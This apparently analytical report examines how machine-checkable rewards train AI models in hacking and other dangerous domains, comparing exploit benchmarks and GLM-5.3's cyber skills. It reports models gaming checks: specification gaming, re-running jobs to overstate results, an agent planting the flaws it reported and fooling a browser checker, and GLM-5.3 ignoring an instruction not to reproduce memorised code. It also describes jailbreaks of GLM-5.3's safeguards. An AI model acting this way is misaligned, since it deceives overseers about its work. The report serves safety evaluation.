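VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also told the government of faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called on December 2 for an immediate move to newer encryption.

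If the companies have not run these attacks at full strength, they have no recovered key to prove that the attacks work on real systems. They may have tested the methods on smaller keys. Success there would be just as clear, but they would have to extrapolate how much computing power a full-sized key would take. Outsiders can't judge that estimate while the methods are secret. A follower that found the same weaknesses could also test them harmlessly on small keys it had made itself.

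### AI research

AI research counts as a dangerous domain because systems that improve their successors might advance faster than people can oversee them. Much of the work has results that a computer can measure, such as a new model's accuracy or training time.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task of this kind. Three models tried to modify a small neural network to reach 94% accuracy on a standard image set in as little training time as possible on one chip. Attempts are scored with an accuracy test and a clock. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record, but it also engaged in specification gaming, which means meeting the terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose.

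*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, which Epoch AI published in October. It measured whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. They had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and write up the results.

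Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated runs, 15% remained, and most of that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A verifier that accepted the best score would therefore reward repeated runs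 as if they were a better method. Running the chosen method again from the start would reveal this, but each repeat uses more chip time.

Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method. So the models had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew, not just coming up with one.

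Practicing on complete research projects takes a lot of compute. At 3,000 chip-hours each, 10,000 scored projects would take 30 million chip-hours. A follower short of chips would have to practice on smaller tasks, such as the image-recognition one, and the skills might not carry over to larger projects.

Epoch AI's test also left out the beginning of research, because people had already decided that a better training method was worth looking for and how to measure it. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question is good, because its value may become clear only after years of other people's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

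A task's difficulty matters even when success is easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Checkability does not explain this gap, since a computer can test inference code by comparing its output and speed with those of existing code, while monitoring a training run can take judgment.

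### Persuasion

A persuasive message succeeds if it changes what someone thinks. A language model can guess whether an argument will be convincing, but confirming that requires testing the argument on people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political position before and after. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by as much as 51%. In one method, a second model learned from earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The system then drafted several replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended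 to make their factual claims less accurate.

The predicting model turns a slow human measurement into a fast automatic one. But it is a proxy, and a student that practiced against it for long enough might learn to get scores that overstate how well it persuades people. The developer would occasionally need new conversations with real people to check for this.

Measuring people directly is noisy. Suppose opinions move by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An experimenter would need about 1,600 people for each style of argument to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one style beats another by 2 points. Reinforcement learning can average out random noise by using more conversations. At 10 minutes each, 10,000 conversations take about 1,700 hours of participants' time. A company could pay for that, so persuasion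 is far easier to practice than anything that requires a laboratory.

Measuring persuasion would be easier still for a company with a popular chatbot or social network, which could track whether users click, buy or sign up after reading a message. These actions are quick to record and very numerous. They also show what people actually do, whereas someone who reports a new opinion in a survey may just be polite, or may return to the old one within weeks. But the users would be subjects of the experiment, and every successful attempt at harmful persuasion would influence a real person.

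A persuasive model is also not enough to sway an election. CSIS points out that political influence requires an audience and access to platforms, which a model doesn't provide by writing propaganda. Developers can measure persuasion in single conversations, at some expense, but they have no comparable test for a campaign, because a campaign happens once and its effects are mixed with those of everything else in the news.

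### Chemistry

In chemistry, predictions are easier to check automatically than whether someone can actually make a substance. A program can estimate many properties of a molecule from its structure, such as how well it dissolves in water. Other software can check whether a proposed way of making a substance uses recognized types of reaction. Both kinds of check are fast enough for reinforcement learning, and a developer can generate a practically unlimited number of molecules to try.

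The estimates are least reliable for molecules unlike those already measured, and a student rewarded for high scores will tend to find molecules that the program scores too highly. A developer could limit this problem by keeping the search close to well-studied substances, but the student would then discover less that was new.

To learn whether a reaction produces the intended substance, someone has to carry it out, then separate and analyze the product. The result is fairly objective and comes in degrees, since chemists can measure the product's amount and purity. But impurities, equipment and technique all affect the result, and some reactions are dangerous to people nearby. Testing what a substance does in a living body requires further experiments, which can take much longer. CSIS judges that AI's abilities in chemistry and biology are advancing rapidly, but that physical steps limit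 them more than in hacking. A follower can use its own computers to practice prediction and planning, but not to learn whether a plan works.

### Comparing the domains

A computer can check whether a software exploit works by running it on a copy of the program. This test doesn't cover choosing a victim or using the access gained.

Network intrusion means moving through an organization's computers, often by combining several exploits with stolen passwords. To test for success, a developer can build a practice network and hide a file in it that only a successful intruder should be able to read. The developer can also give partial credit based on the number of machines reached. But realistic networks take work to build, and a practice network may lack alert defenders. The Hugging Face incident also suggests that a model may find the answer without completing the intended attack.

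A computer can check a biological protocol for missing steps or arithmetic errors, but only a laboratory experiment can show whether it works.

The table below scores each domain on its main result, which is an attack that someone can run for cryptanalysis, a complete project for AI research, and the physical outcome for chemistry and biology. Computed predictions in chemistry and biology would score much better on speed and scale. "Partly" means that a domain passes the test only for some tasks or at considerable cost. The software exploit scores assume a test machine with no outside connections.

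The scores are rough judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because failing each condition has different consequences. A developer can offset random noise with more attempts. A "no" for both speed and scale is much harder to overcome, and only chemistry and biological protocols score "no" on both. A follower can still practice despite a "no" for closeness to harm, but success in practice leaves much of the path to damage untested.

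| Domain | Objective | Fast | Scalable | Low in noise | Graded | Task supply | Safe to run | Close to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network intrusion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cryptanalysis | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| AI research | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
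| Persuasion | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chemistry | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Biological protocols | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

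## How does a machine check that a software exploit works?

A computer checks an exploit by running it against the flawed program and looking for an effect that the program should never allow. In the simplest checks, that effect is a crash. The most demanding checks require proof that the attacker's code ran, but even these leave much of a real attack untested.

### Crashes

Many serious software flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. According to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), they account for more than 70% of high-severity flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. A program with a memory error may keep running with corrupted data and show no sign of trouble. Developers can expose the error by building a test version with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around risky memory operations. When an input triggers an error,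 the sanitizer stops the program and reports the error's type and location.

A crash alone doesn't show which flaw caused it, and a large program may have dozens. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, the model receives a description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. CyberGym runs the input on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program, and counts it as a success if it causes a sanitizer crash only in the unrepaired one.

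This comparison assumes the repair was complete. In the CyberGym experiments, 759 inputs also crashed the repaired version. The researchers traced some of these crashes to nine other flaws that nobody had reported before. In 18 other cases, the original developers had not fully repaired the flaw, so the check rejected inputs that had correctly reproduced it. The researchers then replaced the faulty reference versions.

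Sanitizers also miss flaws that don't involve memory. If a website shows one customer another customer's records, nothing crashes.

### Matching a known flaw

Xiaomi wanted a check it could use as a training reward, and *MiMo-V2.6* explains why the company rejected CyberGym's method. Besides the problem of incomplete repairs, the two versions of a program may differ in ways that are unrelated to the flaw but still change the result. Xiaomi also rejected language models as judges because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

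Xiaomi's own check uses the original sanitizer report for each flaw. A script extracts the type of error and the function in which the program crashed, and an attempt succeeds if its crash matches both. This takes almost no computation, always gives the same result for the same crash, and doesn't need a repaired version of the program. Xiaomi writes the task description from the same report, so it specifies exactly which crash the model has to produce. A language model wrote the CyberGym descriptions, and Xiaomi found that they were often too vague and sometimes wrong.

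The match still does not prove that the model triggered the intended flaw, since two flaws could cause the same type of error in the same function. The precise description also makes the task easier. Brumley (2026) argues in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that naming the faulty function removes much of the work of finding the flaw. A model trained on Xiaomi's tasks therefore gets more practice at reproducing known flaws than at discovering new ones.

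The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of random inputs and records the inputs that reveal flaws. Xiaomi says OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases, more than exist for any other kind of security task. CyberGym puts the total at just over 13,000 vulnerabilities, so Xiaomi may also be counting repeated reports or less serious bugs. Even the lower figure far exceeds the 191 tasks in the codebreaking benchmark.

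Not every vulnerability record can be made into a usable task, because old software can be hard to rebuild once the components it depends on have changed. But developers have automated much of the work. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help turn vulnerability records into 920 test environments, where models have to find, reproduce and repair flaws. Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, reports supplying some companies with up to 10,000 new training environments a month. A shortage of tasks is therefore unlikely to hold a follower back.

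### What Xiaomi's models learned

Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks for Xiaomi's main models. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so if every step had the same mix, the models made about 1,000 hacking attempts per step.

Scores on MiMo Cyber Bench, the company's internal test of reproducing flaws, rose steadily during training for both the large Pro model and the smaller Flash model. The finished Pro model scored 80.2 and Flash scored 77.2, while the previous generation's Pro model had scored 0.0. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that difference, because the new models also had different earlier training and a final stage of distillation from specialized teachers. Its effect is clearer in the 9-billion-parameter student, whose 15.7-point gain after distillation came from reinforcement learning alone.

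Reproducing a flaw is also much easier than exploiting it. Pro and Flash were only three points apart on MiMo Cyber Bench, but they scored 17.8 and 6.0 on ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit.

### Proving that unauthorized code ran

To take control of a computer, an attacker usually has to turn a memory error into a way of running their own code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this, using 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model starts with an input that triggers it and has to develop that input into an exploit.

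Each test system contains a newly generated secret value, called a flag, where the model has no permission to read it. If the model submits the correct value, it must have run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. The researchers turn sanitizers off for these tests because a sanitizer would stop the program at the first memory error, before the exploit could do anything. They also remove built-in commands from V8 that would let the model read files without an exploit.

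By default, ExploitGym also turns off common defenses, such as placing code and data at unpredictable locations in memory. The researchers later turned these defenses on and had the models retry the tasks they had solved. Claude Mythos Preview had exploited 157 flaws with the defenses off, and it succeeded on 45 of those with them on. A captured flag is therefore good evidence that an exploit works on the test system, but weaker evidence that it would work on a well-protected computer.

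### Sixteen milestones

If the check is a flag, a model that completes most of an exploit but fails at the last step gets no credit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 milestones and checks each one separately. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, with V8's standard defenses on, including a sandbox that confines the damage from a memory error to a restricted area.

| Stage | Milestones | Evidence that the computer looks for |
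|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | The faulty function and lines of code ran |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | The flawed and repaired versions behaved differently |
| Controlling memory inside the sandbox | 4 | The exploit passed random tests of access to V8's internal data |
| Controlling memory outside the sandbox | 5 | The exploit located hidden memory regions, or read and changed random values there |
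| Taking full control | 2 | The exploit redirected the program to a random address, or ran code that set a random label |

For the memory and control milestones, the checker runs each submission three times, with new secret values and a different memory layout. The model gets credit only if all three runs succeed. The checker rejected 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which might have worked once but failed when the layout changed. For the same reason, a model can't succeed by copying the addresses in a published exploit, though it may still remember the technique. Exploits that work only some of the time also get no credit, though an attacker with several chances might still find them useful.

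The milestones make the benchmark more useful for training because they separate attempts that gained control of some memory from those that only caused a crash, even when no attempt takes full control. Checking a submission usually takes a few seconds at most. But experts had to design the checks around how V8 works, and some of the checks would have to be adapted for another program.

Even when the check is exact, a model's score can understate its ability if the model gives up too early. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 of the ExploitBench tasks. When the model could stop at any time, it reached 32.4% of the milestones and often gave up on exploits that it was able to take further. It reached 67.0% when the researchers kept telling it to continue and restarted it from a summary of its work whenever it repeatedly gave up.

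### Agents that fool the check

Cross-site scripting is a common website flaw that lets an attacker run a malicious script in another user's browser. A machine can check for it by opening the page in a real browser and seeing whether the script runs. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) found that this check is badly inadequate when the agent searching for flaws has access to the website's source code and server.

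Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found three ways around the check. Sometimes it edited the website's database or code to plant the flaw that it then reported. Sometimes it put the script directly into the browser that the checker was watching. And sometimes it reported attacks that harmed nobody else because the script ran only in the attacker's own browser, or that required the powers of an administrator whom the website was supposed to trust.

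The researchers added safeguards one at a time and tested the agent on 27 web applications. In the table, each row after the second includes the safeguards from the rows above it.

| Check | Reports accepted | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 |
| A real browser must run the script | 111 | 10 |
| The test uses a fresh copy of the website | 67 | 13 |
| The attacker works over the network and the victim only browses | 32 | 14 |
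| The attacker and the victim have separate accounts | 14 | 14 |

With the browser check, the agent found twice as many real flaws, because it no longer stopped early after wrongly judging that it had succeeded. But the check also accepted 101 reports of flaws that weren't real. If a developer had used the check as a training reward, about 9 in 10 rewarded reports would have been wrong, and the model could have learned to cheat more often.

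With every safeguard in place, the check accepted no false reports in this test or in a larger one on 50 applications, where it accepted 30 reports. People must still decide in advance who counts as an attacker and who counts as a victim. Lyu and colleagues took these roles from each application's security documentation where they could. If they had given the attacker's role to someone the website allows to publish scripts, the check would have accepted an ordinary feature as a flaw.

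### Programs with several flaws

Even carefully prepared test programs contain flaws that their designers don't know about. Brumley says that half the programs in a hacking contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, had such flaws, although experts had made them for the contest. A checker that accepts only the intended flaw therefore rejects real discoveries, but if it accepts any crash, a model can keep earning rewards by finding the easiest flaw.

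Brumley's solution lets the model submit any number of inputs and credits each distinct flaw once. The checker groups crashes by the sequence of function calls that led to them, and inputs that trigger nothing lower the score. The grouping needs care because one flaw can cause crashes that look different. The model isn't told how many flaws the program has, since a real auditor wouldn't know.

ExploitGym has a similar problem, because a flag proves that unauthorized code ran but not which flaw let it run. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags without using the assigned flaw as intended, and Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226 that way. Sometimes a model found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally a model concluded that the assigned flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the program for another.

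Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore use two AI agents as judges to read the record of each successful attempt and decide whether it used the assigned flaw. On 58 attempts that experts had labeled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed on 56. For most models, both judges reviewed every captured flag. They agreed with each other on 294 of 313, and people settled the rest.

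The benchmark needs this judgment so that models can be compared on the same task and defenders can learn how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker doesn't care which flaw provides access, so a developer who only wanted a better hacking model could reward any captured flag and skip the judge, though the model might then practice only on the easiest flaw in each program.

### From a proven exploit to a successful attack

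ExploitBench identifies the exact version of V8 under attack and gives the model a copy to experiment on. The model has 300 turns, each allowing one action such as running a command or submitting an exploit, and a failed submission only uses up a turn. On a real target, the attacker may have to guess the software version, and one failed attempt could crash the program and alert its owner. Lee and Brumley warn against reading ExploitBench scores as the success rate of real attacks. The benchmark doesn't test whether an exploit works under uncertain conditions, avoids security software or gives the attacker lasting access.

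None of the exploit checks described here includes a live defender, who might disconnect a machine, change passwords or repair the flaw during the attack. A developer could partly test stealth by installing detection software on a practice machine and counting its alerts, but a model that learned to avoid those alerts might still be caught by different software or an attentive person. Lasting access would take longer to check, because the test system would have to go through days of normal use and maintenance.

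The choice of target is even harder to score. A target's value to a criminal depends on what data the organization holds, how badly it needs its computers and whether it would pay a ransom, and a test machine contains none of this information.

Simulated networks cover more of an attack than single-program tests do. *PACEbench* (2025) ranks simulations of multi-step break-ins among the most advanced hacking benchmarks. Lee and Brumley cite one study, Incalmo, in which hacking systems built on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 could not complete attacks across several machines. A computer can score these exercises, but the designer decides in advance which file is worth stealing and how any simulated defenders can respond.

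## Have follower models passed their teachers at hacking?

Follower models have passed some of the closed models they may have learned from, but not the strongest ones. The clearest case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026. It writes exploits about as well as the best closed model of April 2026, but much worse than the best closed models of August. Practice on hacking tasks probably explains much of its improvement, but Z.ai has published too little about its training to rule out that distillation also contributed a lot.

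### Two months of further training

Z.ai had released the previous version, GLM-5.2, on June 16. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), both versions have the same base model, and every gain came from post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that this included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai then held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safety and security controls.

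The table gives Z.ai's published scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, ExploitBench counts milestones on the way to full control of a browser engine, and ExploitGym counts working exploits. The ExploitGym scores are out of 869 tasks, and the others are percentages.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 29 | 39 |
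| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 105 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 36 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 80 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 216 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 on all three tests, if the scores are matched to the right models. Z.ai's table has eight models but only seven scores for each exploit test. The model without scores is probably DeepSeek's, which is absent from Z.ai's notes on ExploitGym. If so, Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 on ExploitBench, close to the 38.1 that the US government measured independently.

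GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 on the hardest work. Its CyberGym score rose by less than a tenth, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled and its ExploitGym successes within two hours more than tripled. Its lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym is about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, so it could easily be chance. It is also unclear which Anthropic model GLM-5.3 beat. Z.ai labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the 83.8 score to Mythos 5.

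ExploitGym's time limits favor fast models. Z.ai calculates the time from each model's typical speed, which is 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 can write about as much in two hours as Kimi K3 can in six. At those limits, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70. Speed accounts for about half of the gap between them at two hours.

The closed models also gained more from extra time. When the limit rose from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 40 more, Fable 5 solved 66 more and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77 more. GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank to 10 tasks, which is too small to mean much. Z.ai names only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models it ran on this test, so the closed models' scores may come from other testers who used somewhat different methods.

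### Outside tests of exploit writing

Government testers have obtained ExploitBench scores close to Z.ai's for three of the other models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 21.4 for GLM-5.2 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This agreement makes Z.ai's 54.4 for GLM-5.3 more believable but doesn't confirm it.

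The joint test also shows that a percentage of milestones can hide a large difference in completed attacks. Kimi K3 could often begin an attack on the browser engine, but it did not reach the last milestone, running its own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 on average.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has criticized its safeguards, so they had some incentive to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous.

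Japan's AI Safety Institute also reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose makers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have required only one click from the victim. The fix gives the attacker a considerable head start, so the experiment shows skill at exploiting flaws more than at discovering them.

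### Attacks on whole networks

AISI's main test of a complete break-in is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. The network has no defenders, and nothing happens if the model sets off an alert.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan.

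Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the joint test, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten, and Mythos Preview had already reached six in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Against a real company, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

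For GLM-5.3, the best evidence on longer attacks comes from Irregular, an AI security company. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, as of the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the company's multistage scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

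Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reached correct answers by remembering code. The tests asked models to find bugs that researchers had added to open-source programs. A model that remembers the original program can look for differences instead of analyzing the code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them the model had already found the flaw.

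No rule forbade this, and closed models did it too. But in separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway. A verifier that checks only the answer would reward such a run, though this doesn't show that Z.ai's training caused the behavior. The behavior does mean that tests built on familiar open-source code probably overstate how well models find flaws in unfamiliar programs.

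### How many months behind?

Estimates of recent followers' lag in hacking range from about four to seven months. Besides the government assessments and Epoch AI's index, one study rates models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. It used 291 new tasks, with time estimates from ten security professionals, as well as older benchmarks, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*. A summary on agentlab-fun, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the lag for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

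| Source of estimate | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Study of task lengths | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lower end of AISI's July estimate comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, a model from February. The upper end comes from the simulated networks. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few networks, but the difference between the two ends fits the other evidence that followers are weaker at long attacks than at separate skills.

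The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ on whether it has caught up with the closed models of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared and AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded. Counting back from August, a lag of four months puts GLM-5.3 level with the April models, while a lag of six to seven months puts it level with the closed models of January or February. Anthropic's experiment suggests that GLM-5.3 has matched the April jump in exploit writing, but an index that gives more weight to other hacking skills could still place it lower.

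A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In the study of task lengths, the length of tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. A follower 5.7 months behind would therefore manage tasks about half as long.

Closed models have improved since GLM-5.3 came out, and follower models may have too. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have no published outside test of its hacking skills yet. Its high general scores are a poor substitute, because Kimi K3 also had high general scores but was weak at writing exploits.

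### Has GLM-5.3 caught up?

GLM-5.3 is probably now more useful than the leading US models to an ordinary user who wants help with an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable models for exploits, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. It refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

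GLM-5.3 may also be cheaper to use. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2. AISI used list prices, and GLM-5.3's costs may differ.

The answer changes when the closed models' safeguards are off. CAISI disabled the external safeguards on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, though the models themselves could still refuse requests, and measured ExploitBench scores of 38.1 and 57.2. Z.ai's score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 is well above Opus 4.8's and slightly below Mythos Preview's. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained far ahead, at 78.0 and 76.5. GLM-5.3 has therefore roughly caught up with the underlying ability of April's closed models, but not with that of the closed models available when it launched.

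No published test shows a follower carrying out an attack that was beyond every closed model at the time, but GLM-5.3 may have surpassed one of its teachers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the analytics company Graphistry suggested in June that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond. If Graphistry was right about Opus 4.8, the follower scored below that teacher on both exploit tests in June and above it in August. Either training against a verifier or distilling from a better teacher could explain the change.

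### Distillation from a stronger model

Z.ai's statement that every gain came from post-training doesn't exclude distillation, because post-training can include imitating another model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, so copying them could in principle account for the whole improvement. Only beating every available teacher would rule this out, and GLM-5.3 did that only on CyberGym, by a margin that could be due to chance.

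However, Z.ai would have had trouble getting the most useful material. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and the leading companies restrict exploit work on the models they sell. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at exploits because it relies on distillation. If a follower that mainly copies tends to be good at coding but poor at exploits, GLM-5.3's exploit skill needs another source.

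Distillation could still have helped indirectly. A teacher's answers to ordinary programming tasks show how to search a large program, use a debugger and recover from a mistake. Those skills could raise a student's success rate at exploits from almost zero to a level where it can learn from practice. Z.ai was not one of the three Chinese developers that Anthropic publicly accused of distilling Claude, but that is weak evidence that Z.ai didn't do it, since Anthropic could have failed to detect it.

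### Training aimed at the tests

Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 on tasks very similar to those in the benchmarks. CyberGym draws on public records, and a developer looking for practice material would probably use the same kind. Z.ai would have had a further reason to train on such tasks if it had already decided to advertise its hacking scores. It published no hacking benchmark results for GLM-5.2, then made them a central part of the GLM-5.3 launch.

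Public tests appear to have overstated the ability of the earlier model, GLM-5.2. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored close to the leading closed models on public mathematics and science questions. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Harder tasks tend to widen the gaps between models' scores, so training on public questions does not account for all of this difference.

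The outside evidence is strong enough to reject training aimed at benchmarks as the main explanation for GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits. Z.ai didn't design Irregular's scenarios, Anthropic's comparison or the Firefox experiment, and in the first two GLM-5.3 either beat earlier open-weight models or came close to a leading closed one. Such training more plausibly explains its small lead on CyberGym, where six quite different models all scored between 77 and 85.

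### Better coding in general

An exploit is a program, so a better programmer should write better exploits. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. The model also improved at ordinary software work. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, and that it came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test run by an outside company.

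Comparing models with similar coding scores shows how much this leaves unexplained:

| Model | DeepSWE | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 66.9 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.5 | 32.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.7 | 78.0 |

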